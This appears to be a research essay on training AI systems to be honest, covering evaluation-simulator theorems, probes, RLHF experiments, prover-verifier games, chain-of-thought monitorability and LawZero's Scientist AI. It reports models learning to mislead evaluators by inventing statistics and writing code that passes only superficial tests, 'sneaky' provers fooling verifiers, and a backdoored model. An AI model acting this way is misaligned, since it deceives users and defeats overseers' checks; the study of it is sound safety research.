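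In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to put the simulation of evaluators to good use. They trained a small language model to judge one-digit sums and rewarded it for accepting wrong answers, sometimes more than for rejecting them. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. When the researchers described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all after training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for a model trained with the same kind of reward but without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs did not produce the effect. The method also requires developers to understand a mistake well enough to describe it, which was easy here because the researchers had designed the mistake themselves.

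### Feedback without mistakes

Correct labels remove the reward for copying mistakes, but they don't rule out the simulator. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. In the invented version below, the agent trains on the first four snippets and sees the fifth only afterwards.

| Task | Code | Truth | Engineer | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
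|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the prices in a list | `len(prices)` | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Count the prices in a list | `len(prices) - 1` | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Find the higher of two prices | `max(a, b)` | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Find the higher of two prices | `min(a, b)` | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Check whether two prices add up to a total | `a + b == total` | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

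The last snippet has a subtle bug. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so the code's check that 0.1 and 0.2 add up to 0.3 fails. The engineer doesn't know this, tries the code with 1, 2 and 3, and approves it. Both agents scored four out of four in training, so the training labels don't distinguish between them.

If a colleague corrected the engineer's label and the developers added the fifth snippet to the training set, the honest agent would score five. But an agent that simulates both the engineer and the colleague would also score five, and it would give the wrong answer on the next bug that neither of them knows about.

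Theorem 5.2 generalizes this. Let *S* be the set of conditions that occur in training. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in *S* but would make some outside it, and suppose training does not favor any of the agents that are robustly capable on *S* over the others. Training may then produce an evaluation simulator.

The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable true answer with the goal of matching *E*. Within *S*, the best guess about the truth is always the best guess about the evaluator's verdict too, so the same policies are optimal for both goals. An agent that tries to match *E* everywhere is therefore robustly capable on *S*. If training can produce any agent that is robustly capable on *S*, it can produce this one, which will repeat the evaluator's mistakes outside *S*. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent stays competent in new situations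 but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training.

Economists have designed reward schemes that lead people to reveal what they privately know. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the winner actually receives the object. A deployed model normally gets no reward for its answers, so developers depend on the goal that training has left in it rather than on such a scheme.

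### How far the result reaches

Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either one. Theorem 5.2 is therefore about what developers can guarantee, and it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the simulator. It would still hold if 99 out of 100 training runs produced honest agents. If the simulator counts as robustly capable, the conclusion follows almost directly from indifference, so the dispute is over whether real training is indifferent in this sense.

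The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no feedback strategy based only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But ordinary training may not be indifferent between honest and dishonest agents that behave alike, even if it scores only behaviour. The network it finds also depends on the network's design, its starting weights and how the software adjusts them, and these might favour honesty.

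The theorems also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This leaves out the problem of matching an AI system's concepts to human ones, which makes the developers' task easier and so does little to weaken an impossibility result. But without shared variables, it is unclear what an honest answer would be when a question refers to something that the agent's model doesn't contain. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1, but not Theorem 5.2, also assume that the agent's answer doesn't affect the facts that determine its score, which excludes forecasts that change what they predict.

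Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. Their definition allows this, because an "agent" needs only a policy for each set of conditions and doesn't have to want anything. It is less clear that Scientist AI meets the other premises. Its training score depends on a prior and a fixed dataset, and nobody rates its answers. Bengio and colleagues also require that only the posterior achieve the lowest possible score, which would rule out ties, but a working system would still have to meet that requirement. They concede that the design solves ELK only in part, because the network might hold beliefs that it can't express in words. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers.

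### Feedback from activations

In the formal definition, a training score can depend only on what developers observe. If they observe activations as well as answers, they can give different scores to two agents that answer identically, so training can favor one over the other. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods as a source of feedback.

To favour honesty, such feedback would have to distinguish the agent's best guess about the truth from its estimate of the evaluator's verdict. A probe fitted to the first four code snippets can't do this, because the truth and the verdict agree on all of them and it could be tracking either one. Once the probe's reading counts towards the score, training may also change the activations in ways that improve the reading.

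*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separated truth from expectation by telling a model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a user would expect false statements from it. Probes trained on more ordinary true and false statements performed poorly on this test, but a probe trained on all the kinds of data did well. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which statements were true.

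Another idea is to look inside the agent for a model of the evaluator. Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed penalising any reporter that developers could easily adapt to predict human behaviour. The center's counterexample was a simulator whose internal calculation had been scrambled. It gives the same answers as the unscrambled version, but adapting it is as hard as building a model of people from scratch.

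Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator relies on where one particular predictor stores each fact, so it fails if that arrangement changes. A human simulator needs only the footage, so it should work with almost any predictor. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and producing nonsense for all others. Memorising is easy if the predictor follows a few simple rules, even if it is very large.

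### A preference for simpler models

Training might also favour honest agents without any extra feedback. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Mingard and colleagues randomly set a small network's weights and found a bias towards functions with short descriptions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that keeping weights small, a common practice in training, also strongly favours functions that a short program can compute. If these results carry over to large models, Theorem 5.2's assumption that training is indifferent does not hold.

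Developers would then have to show that the honest agent is simpler than every simulator that scores equally well. In the code example, whether it is depends on the engineer. If she understands programming well but has a few odd blind spots, simulating her requires learning what correct code is and memorising the exceptions, so honesty is simpler. If she approves anything that passes three obvious tests, simulating her may be much simpler than understanding how computers store decimals. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the more general objection that explaining a network's success by its bias towards simplicity presupposes that simpler models are better.

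Harris and colleagues expect a preference for simple rules to help with some evaluator errors but not others. A model may ignore scattered mistakes because a rule that reproduced each one would be complicated. But "agree with the user" is a simple rule, and the model is likely to learn it if it explains many of the labels.

A model's preference may also be unstable. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, showed language models a series of obviously true or false claims with correct labels, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan (false). They then asked about claims that are true but sound false, or the reverse, such as that Mercury's day is longer than its year (true). Copies of the same model saved at different points in training swung between following what is true and what sounds true. In a related arithmetic test, one model's accuracy was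 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens (fragments of text), 0% after 2.19 trillion and about 82% after 2.21 trillion.

The labelled claims were in the prompt and didn't change the models' weights, so the tests are only an analogy to training a reporter. Larger models did better on many of the tests but still switched back and forth on harder ones. Averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the swings in the arithmetic test but didn't eliminate them. Developers who relied on a built-in preference for truth would have to check that the copy they were about to train still had it.

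## Experiments on readers misled by written explanations

Theory doesn't settle how easily people believe a false explanation, or whether training on approval makes false explanations more convincing. Researchers have tested both on human readers, mostly with models that are now old or small. A model may write a misleading explanation because someone told it to argue for a falsehood, because training rewarded it for convincing people, or because it is wrong and explains its mistake as fluently as anything else. The argument against written theories concerns the second cause, rewards for convincing people. Experiments that instruct a model to argue for a falsehood show how much a text can change readers' beliefs, but not that ordinary training produces such texts.

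### False explanations of news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, collected 11,780 ratings of news headlines from 589 people in the United States. Each person rated 20 headlines, some true and some false, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI system's verdict on each headline and could revise their rating. One group saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while the other also saw a reason. Everyone received both correct and incorrect verdicts.

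GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the explanations. Danry and colleagues gave it a headline followed by "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", and it completed the sentence whether or not the verdict was right. They ranked the explanations for relevance and lack of repetition, checked the facts and the logic, and kept 28 headlines, each with one honest explanation and one deceptive one, which they define as an explanation that argues for the wrong verdict. The honest and deceptive sets did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. By the stricter definition, GPT-3 misled people but did not deceive them, because it had no evident goal that their false beliefs would serve.

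A wrong label on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. So the label alone produced about 70% of the total shift in both cases.

That proportion matters for the comparison with activations because a probe, like a label, gives a verdict without an explanation. If people react to a wrong probe reading as they did to a wrong label, replacing explanations with probes would remove the extra persuasion but leave most of the effect. Danry and colleagues didn't test this, and people may trust a probe more or less than a label from an unnamed AI system.

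Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not registered this comparison in advance. They suggest that false explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as fake news does. But part of the difference could come from the limits of the rating scale. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. The result therefore doesn't show that falsehoods are easier to argue for when readers start out undecided.

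Participants' scores on a short test of careful thinking made no significant difference to the effect of wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. The test consisted of three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people resist an intuitive but wrong first answer. In earlier research, people with high scores were better at recognising misinformation. Three questions are a crude measure, though, and the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

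People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suspect that overconfidence was the cause. But participants rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, so the explanation may have made some of them feel well informed.

Bad logic weakened the effect for false headlines. An explanation is logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict is true. "No drug that leaves the body within an hour harms the liver, and this drug leaves within an hour" is a valid argument that a drug is safe for the liver, even though the first claim is false. "Doctors have prescribed it for years" is not valid, because a drug can be both popular and harmful. People believed false headlines less when the explanations were invalid than when they were valid (regression coefficient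 −0.35). For true headlines, validity made no significant difference, and even invalid explanations made people doubt the headlines.

Teaching people to spot invalid arguments might therefore help against text like GPT-3's. It would help less against a model that reasons correctly from a false premise, because the reader then has to know the facts.

### Training on approval

Danry and colleagues requested the false explanations they studied, whereas *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined models that nobody had told to mislead. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of approval training. A reward model learns to predict people's judgments, and the main model then learns to write text that the reward model scores highly.

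Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained it once with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with one based on the general preferences of chatbot users. They trained another model to write programs. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, but in a pilot study, evaluators usually ran two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

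People then judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which was which. The 35 readers had three minutes per answer. The 10 programming students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and basis of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
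| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which tasks it failed.

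The acceptance rates from before approval training give a rough idea of how often plain error misleads people. The models had then learned only by imitating human-written arguments and correct programs, yet people accepted 30% to 47% of their wrong outputs. Approval training raised that share by 18 to 24 percentage points, so plain error could account for more than half of the wrong outputs that people accepted afterward.

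Training also changed the text itself. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In an answer about academic publishing, it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on tests. One program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same task passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

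As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with the same method but rewarded them only for correct outputs. These models became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. Because the models weren't rewarded for their arguments, their arguments about the passages were often unconvincing, and readers tended to answer that they were unsure. This suggests that the larger rise came from what the other models were rewarded for, not from reinforcement learning itself.

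Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe could pick out bad outputs from a model's activations. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than guessing on the approval-trained models. Those models' activations may not have represented the bad outputs as wrong, which would have left the probe nothing to detect.

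### Missing text in the question-answering experiment

The models may not have known the correct answers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the experiment and found that its code cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens, although the full passages averaged about 5,000. When they had GPT-4o compare the short versions with the originals, it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received no passage at all.

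Under these conditions, the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model could not have identified correct answers, but it could still favour arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the version that used chatbot users' preferences. They switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, let the model reason before it answered, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they removed the restored text but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

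Wen told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work on the same passages hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids and that the paper doesn't mention the restriction.

The criticism weakens the reported numbers more than the underlying idea. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they write that training on user feedback has already had this effect in deployed products. Their corrected run shows that a model can learn to be accurate when both it and the reward model have the necessary information. The argument against written theories concerns cases where the model has information that its evaluator lacks. Neither experiment tested this, because the model and the reward model both lacked the passage in the original and both had it in the corrected run. A better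 test would give the full passage to the model and withhold it from the reward model.

Harris and colleagues' 2026 experiment with one-digit sums comes closer to that case, because a language model can presumably add such numbers and the reward still favoured accepting wrong sums. But the experiment measured the model's verdicts, not whether people found its explanations convincing.

Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes are any easier to spot. If readers still accepted 70% of its wrong answers, the improvement in accuracy alone would reduce misleading answers from about 35 in 100 to about 20.

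The programming experiment has a milder version of the same fault. The code used to run it shortened roughly a third of the task descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Nobody has rerun the experiment with these problems fixed. For now it is the better evidence that rewarding a model for passing superficial checks makes its mistakes harder to find, but it used ten evaluators and a reward that only approximated their approval.

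### Provers and verifiers

If a model can learn to exploit a weak evaluator, developers could try to strengthen the evaluator at the same time. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct.

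In each round of training, the verifier first learned to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then practised two roles, with its prompt specifying which one to play. In the helpful role, its reward was highest for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that did so.

For each problem and role, the prover wrote a batch of solutions. Let *V′* be the verifier's score for one solution minus the average score of the whole batch, that solution included. The reward was:

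- *V′* if *V′* > 0 and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky)
- −*V′* if *V′* > 0 and the solution does not suit the role
- −1 if *V′* ≤ 0

Under this rule, even a correct solution from the helpful prover earns −1 if it is less convincing than average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that was a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't suit the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and otherwise equalled the verifier's score. This worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the maths.

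Over the rounds, the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. Early solutions often contained several obvious errors, while a later one might go wrong only in turning a sentence of the problem into an equation. The verifier also improved, which Kirchner and colleagues measured by training new provers solely to fool it. A verifier one hundredth the size of the prover withstood all of these new provers after the initial round, at least for 8,000 training steps. They could still fool a verifier one thousandth the size until the fourth round.

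A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover of the same size can more easily predict its mistakes. A verifier one ten-thousandth the size of the prover made training unstable.

The training made the helpful prover's solutions easier for people to check, even though no people took part in the game. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, and they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. In a pilot study with design flaws, their accuracy on sneaky solutions declined over the rounds but remained fairly high. If that decline holds up, training that makes helpful solutions clearer also makes sneaky solutions better at fooling people.

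The sneaky prover doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because its prompt told it to be sneaky. A different attacker comes closer, because its reward was simply the verifier's score, regardless of whether the solution was correct. Kirchner and colleagues counted this attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct. Against the verifier one thousandth the prover's size, it kept succeeding until the fourth round, although nothing in the reward required wrong answers. This is the most direct evidence here that selecting text for its effect on a reader can make the text false. But the reader was a small model, and Kirchner and colleagues describe these attackers as sneaky provers too, so the prompt may have contributed.

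When Kirchner and colleagues took the reader out of the score and rewarded a prover only for correct final answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors took longer to check them and made more mistakes. The helpful prover from the game remained as easy to check as the original model, but it solved fewer problems than the prover trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss in performance a legibility tax. Written explanations that no reader has judged can therefore become hard for people to understand, which is also the main drawback of activations.

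### Rewarding informative reasoning

Training could also reward something other than approval or correctness. Scientist AI would score theories by their probability, and Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model's written reasoning for how much it reveals about the output that follows. They measure this as mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If two answers seem equally likely and the reasoning settles which one the model will give, it supplies one bit of information.

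The method needs neither correct labels nor a judge, so it doesn't train the model to please one. Bakker and Anwar, with two colleagues, tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and monitoring improved in all three. The method also made the reasoning more consistent with the output. Readers can therefore better predict what the model will conclude, but they can't assume that the conclusion is true. A toxicity model could reason openly from a false mechanism to a false verdict and still earn the full reward.

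Developers already use written reasoning to oversee AI agents, often by having a second model read it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI's researchers concluded that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

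## Scientist AI: theories sampled by probability instead of approval

Developers who stop rewarding a model for convincing people could reward correct answers instead. That works for grade-school maths, but nobody has an answer key for why a new drug injures the liver. LawZero's planned system, Scientist AI, would score a theory by its prior multiplied by its likelihood. Software can calculate or estimate both without anyone judging whether the theory is convincing. Bengio and colleagues described the design without equations in 2025 and published definitions and theorems for its central part in July 2026.

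### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor is a neural network that takes a statement, along with any conditions to assume, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. Language models instead compute the probability of which words come next. Suppose it is certain that a drug harms the liver, and there are four equally natural ways to say so. A language model would give each wording a probability of about 0.25, but the Predictor should return a number close to 1 for all four.

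The probabilities of statements can also be multiplied to get the probability of a whole argument. If the Predictor gives 0.9 to "the body turns the drug into substance M" and, assuming that, 0.8 to "M kills liver cells", the probability that both are true is 0.72. Multiplying word probabilities gives only the chance that someone would write the passage. This assumes that the Predictor's probability for a statement about livers is the probability that the statement is true, not that people would say it. LawZero tries to ensure this by labelling the training data.

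The Explainer is a second trained model. It proposes unobserved statements that might help to answer a query, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. For example, if the query is whether the drug will harm patients, the Explainer might propose "M builds up in the liver". Suppose the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.6, and puts the probability of harm at 0.9 if the statement is true and 0.2 if it is false. The answer is the weighted average, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. When there are several statements, they have too many true/false combinations to go through, so the system samples some and averages the results. It can return the proposed statements alongside the answer as an explanation. The Predictor can also answer directly, which is faster but less reliable.

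In the 2025 version, a "world model" would write whole theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and an "inference machine" would average over them. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues require only the Predictor to match the posterior. The Explainer, which writes the text that people read, doesn't have to match it. They call the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth".

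### Sampling in proportion to a score

Posterior matching means training a system to produce theories in proportion to their posterior probability, or to report that probability. This is difficult because a theory's posterior is its score divided by the total score of all possible theories, and nobody can list them all. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) avoid this problem because their training needs the score of only one theory at a time.

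A GFlowNet builds an object step by step. Its choices can be pictured as water that enters at a blank page and runs through branching pipes to the finished theories, each of which receives an amount equal to its score. In the earlier liver example, the scores were 0.08 for direct damage and 0.12 for a breakdown product. If the breakdown theory comes in two versions, in which the product either poisons liver cells (0.09) or provokes the immune system (0.03), then 0.20 units enter, 0.12 flow towards the breakdown product, and 0.09 of those go on to the poisoning theory. A network that chooses its steps in these proportions picks the breakdown product with probability 0.6 and then poisoning with probability 0.75, so it writes the poisoning theory 45% of the time. This equals the theory's posterior, 0.09 divided by 0.20. According to *GFlowState* (2026), Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proved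 in 2021 that this works in general if the flow into every intermediate state equals the flow out of it.

The network has to learn these flows. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced a penalty that compares a whole sequence of steps with the final score, because earlier methods passed information back slowly through long sequences. Text written from left to right has only one route to each theory, and the penalty then takes the form given in *AlphaSAGE* (2025), which applies GFlowNets to finance:

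(ln *P* + ln *Z* − ln *R*)²

*R* is the theory's score, *P* is the probability that the network writes it, and *Z* is a number the network also learns. If *Z* is 0.20 and the network writes each of the three theories a third of the time, the penalties are 0.03 for direct damage, 0.09 for poisoning and 0.64 for the immune theory, which the network writes far too often. All three penalties reach zero only when the probabilities are 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 and *Z* equals the sum of the three scores.

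*QFlowNet* (2026), an application to quantum computing, explains that ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the single policy with the highest expected reward. A model trained this way, with the same scores as rewards, would learn to write the poisoning theory every time, even though that theory is probably false.

Sampling in proportion to a score still rewards persuasion if the score comes from readers. If raters gave direct damage 8 points and the other two theories 1 point each, a GFlowNet trained on their ratings would write the direct-damage theory 80% of the time. A system that maximised prior times likelihood would be as unaffected by readers' tastes as Scientist AI. So the choice of score removes the reward for persuasion, while sampling still produces the less probable theories some of the time. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system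 that averages over two equally good theories and has no drive to settle the matter by experiment.

For the Predictor, only the posterior may achieve the lowest training penalty, so a more pleasing set of answers would not do equally well. The 2025 proposal notes an exception for questions that assume something impossible. For example, the probability of harm "given that the patient both took and did not take the drug" is zero divided by zero, so any answer would satisfy the training objective. Bengio and colleagues want to exclude such questions because a system free to choose any answer could choose one for its effect.

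### Working parts and specifications

Researchers use GFlowNets mostly to generate small structured objects such as candidate drugs. They have also trained GFlowNets to generate causal models of data, which is closer to what Scientist AI needs. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that these models were theories about narrow domains, short enough to be generated by networks much smaller than the leading language models, and that nobody had shown how to scale the method up. They also cite a 2024 experiment that used a GFlowNet objective to train a language model to sample its written reasoning approximately in proportion to its posterior probability.

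Much of the rest is a specification. The 2026 paper states what the training penalty must achieve, but not which formula would achieve it at scale. It also sets requirements for the software that would label the training data but gives no algorithm, and it lists efficient approximation of the posterior as future work. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that work was under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. The 2025 plan for the short term was to adapt an existing language model to estimate risks and write short explanations. The full Predictor would start from random weights, because a model that has learned to imitate people may have picked up their goals.

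### Twelve extra bits

Suppose theory A is that a breakdown product caused the liver injury, and theory B adds that the injury is reversible. The data have no bearing on reversibility, so both theories fit equally well, but B is more reassuring. Suppose also that stating B takes 12 more bits than stating A. Each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, so A is 2¹² = 4,096 times as probable as B.

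If raters prefer B, approval training teaches a model to write B nearly every time. A system that chooses between these two theories and matches the posterior perfectly writes B once in 4,097 samples, or about 0.02% of the time. That figure is how often the system would state that the injury is reversible, not the probability that it is, because A is also compatible with a reversible injury.

This result assumes that B is the only persuasive variant of A. If each of the 4,096 possible 12-bit strings turned A into a different persuasive theory that fitted the data, the variants would together be as probable as A. Half of all samples would then be persuasive, and a reader who saw ten of them would have a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one persuasive theory. Each additional bit halves the probability of a variant but doubles the number of possible variants. Their total probability can't stay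 the same at every length, because the probabilities of all theories must add up to 1, but at any one length the prior offers little protection if most additions are persuasive. In practice, most additions would be gibberish or contradict the data. If 41 of the 4,096 worked, those variants would together be about 1% as probable as A.

Readers can also undo the effect of the prior by choosing among samples. With A and B as the only theories, the chance that B is available to them grows quickly:

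| Samples to choose from | Chance that B is among them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

This can happen without anyone reading 1,000 theories, because a thousand toxicologists could each request one and colleagues could pass on the most convincing. Developers could limit the problem by showing each theory's probability next to it, or by releasing one random sample per question.

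Even then, the system differs from one trained on approval, where each reader's choice of B would adjust the weights to make B more likely. Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after the system releases an answer, so readers' enthusiasm for B doesn't make the system write B more often. If their praise later enters the training data, it enters as a record that someone praised B.

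How much the prior penalizes added words depends on the language in which the system measures length. At 12 bits per word, a persuasive passage of ten words from the same list would add 120 bits and reduce the prior by a factor of about 10³⁶. But an efficient code gives common phrases short descriptions. If one theory in eight ended with "and the injury is reversible", the phrase would add only 3 bits, and B would be an eighth as probable as A. A code based on the way people usually write would therefore give short descriptions to their favourite reassurances. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open.

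A length prior also can't rank wordings of equal length. "Of ten such drugs, six do harm" and "Of ten such drugs, four are safe" report the same finding but leave different impressions. The Predictor should give both the same probability, which protects people who look only at the number from the effect of the wording. But posterior matching doesn't determine which wording appears in the explanation, so people who read it don't have that protection.

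### Selecting what people see

The Explainer chooses which statements to mention, which gives it more freedom than choosing their wording. In the earlier example, "M builds up in the liver" led to an answer of 0.62. Suppose the Explainer had instead proposed "the patient takes the drug with food". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.5, and puts the probability of harm at 0.64 if it is true and 0.60 if it is false. The average is again 0.62. A Predictor that obeys the laws of probability must give the same final answer whichever statement it averages over, but a reader of the second explanation would learn about meals and nothing about M.

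Bengio and colleagues suggest training the system to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of the answer. This would discourage the statement about the meal, which barely changes the probability of harm, but it would not determine which of two informative statements the system gives. "The patient carries a gene that speeds up the drug's breakdown" might have the same probabilities as the statement about M. Even if both statements were true, a reader who saw only the one about the gene might wrongly conclude that everyone without the gene was safe.

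Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Explainer the generator, accept that it may sometimes write misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral estimator then evaluates them. Bengio and colleagues (2026) add that training penalises a rationale that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, because it would conflict with the probabilities of the statements in it. This is a good defence against false steps and bad logic, but it is weaker against omission, because the meal explanation contains no false step and its probabilities are consistent. Asking for more detail could help people who know what to ask.

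The Explainer also has a judge, the Predictor, and could learn to exploit its mistakes, as OpenAI's provers did with a fixed verifier. The Predictor has an advantage over human raters because it hasn't been trained to reward charm or confidence. But if developers train the Explainer on the Predictor's judgments, statements that the Predictor wrongly assigns a high probability to would become more common, and people would see them with that probability attached.

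### Estimated likelihoods and unfinished training

In the worked example, A and B had exactly the same likelihood, but a real system would have to estimate each theory's likelihood. A theory of liver injury leaves out most facts about each patient, so its likelihood depends on a sum over the possible values of those facts. Bengio and colleagues would have the neural network approximate this sum, so the network's mistakes would affect the theory's score.

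Small mistakes add up because a likelihood multiplies together the probabilities of many observations. If the network overestimated the probability of each observation under B by 1% relative to A, about 840 observations would offset the 12-bit penalty. The errors might largely cancel if the data are identical and the theories nearly identical, but this is less likely when the theories describe different mechanisms.

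One such error has a predictable direction, because the network tends to underestimate the likelihood of theories whose consequences are hard to compute. Bengio and colleagues use this to explain why the system would use chemistry for large molecules even though quantum physics is more general. Nobody can work through the quantum physics at that scale. This preference is sensible for prediction, but in explanations it can favour a false theory that is easy to compute over a true one that is hard to compute. If theories that are easy for a network to compute are also easy for people to follow, the error would favour the theories readers tend to prefer.

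Training would also stop before it reached the optimum. Whitammer and colleagues' proof that trajectory balance gives exact sampling applies when the penalty is at its minimum. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) adds that training must have some chance of trying every sequence of steps. If theories can be any length, no finite training run could try them all. Bengio and colleagues compare the task to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The network learns the height of each place it visits and must infer where other peaks might be. A GFlowNet may then draw too many samples from a region it has learned well and misrepresent other probable regions. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) illustrates this with a distribution made up of rings.

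Bengio and colleagues would give the system every existing human theory as a candidate, to reduce the risk of missing a good one. Each theory's probability would still depend on its prior and likelihood. But scientists publish and remember theories partly because they find them convincing, so the system would start its search from theories that people already favored. It could miss an unpopular theory that nobody wrote down, and the popular theories would then receive the probability that should have gone to it.

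LawZero's general reply is that more computing brings the answers closer to the posterior, whereas it can make an approval-trained model better at pleasing people. The accuracy results in the 2026 paper hold in the limit of unlimited computing, and Bengio and colleagues leave quantifying the error that remains at any given point to future work. Until then, they would widen the safety margins and have the system withhold an answer when it is too uncertain. They also argue that errors coordinated enough to cause serious harm would be rare.

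There is no particular reason for errors from unfinished training to be persuasive, apart from those caused by the bias towards theories that need little computation. Approval training, by contrast, favours errors that readers accept. But readers can still believe an ordinary mistake, and in Wen and colleagues' experiments they often did so even before approval training.

### Probable hypotheses that contain agents

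Removing readers from the score helps only if the prior is trustworthy. In a 2016 blog post about the Solomonoff prior, Paul Christiano argued that a prior based on length could favour hypotheses that contain agents with their own goals. The Solomonoff prior considers every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each additional bit. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a 2020 post by Mark Xu, explains the argument in detail.

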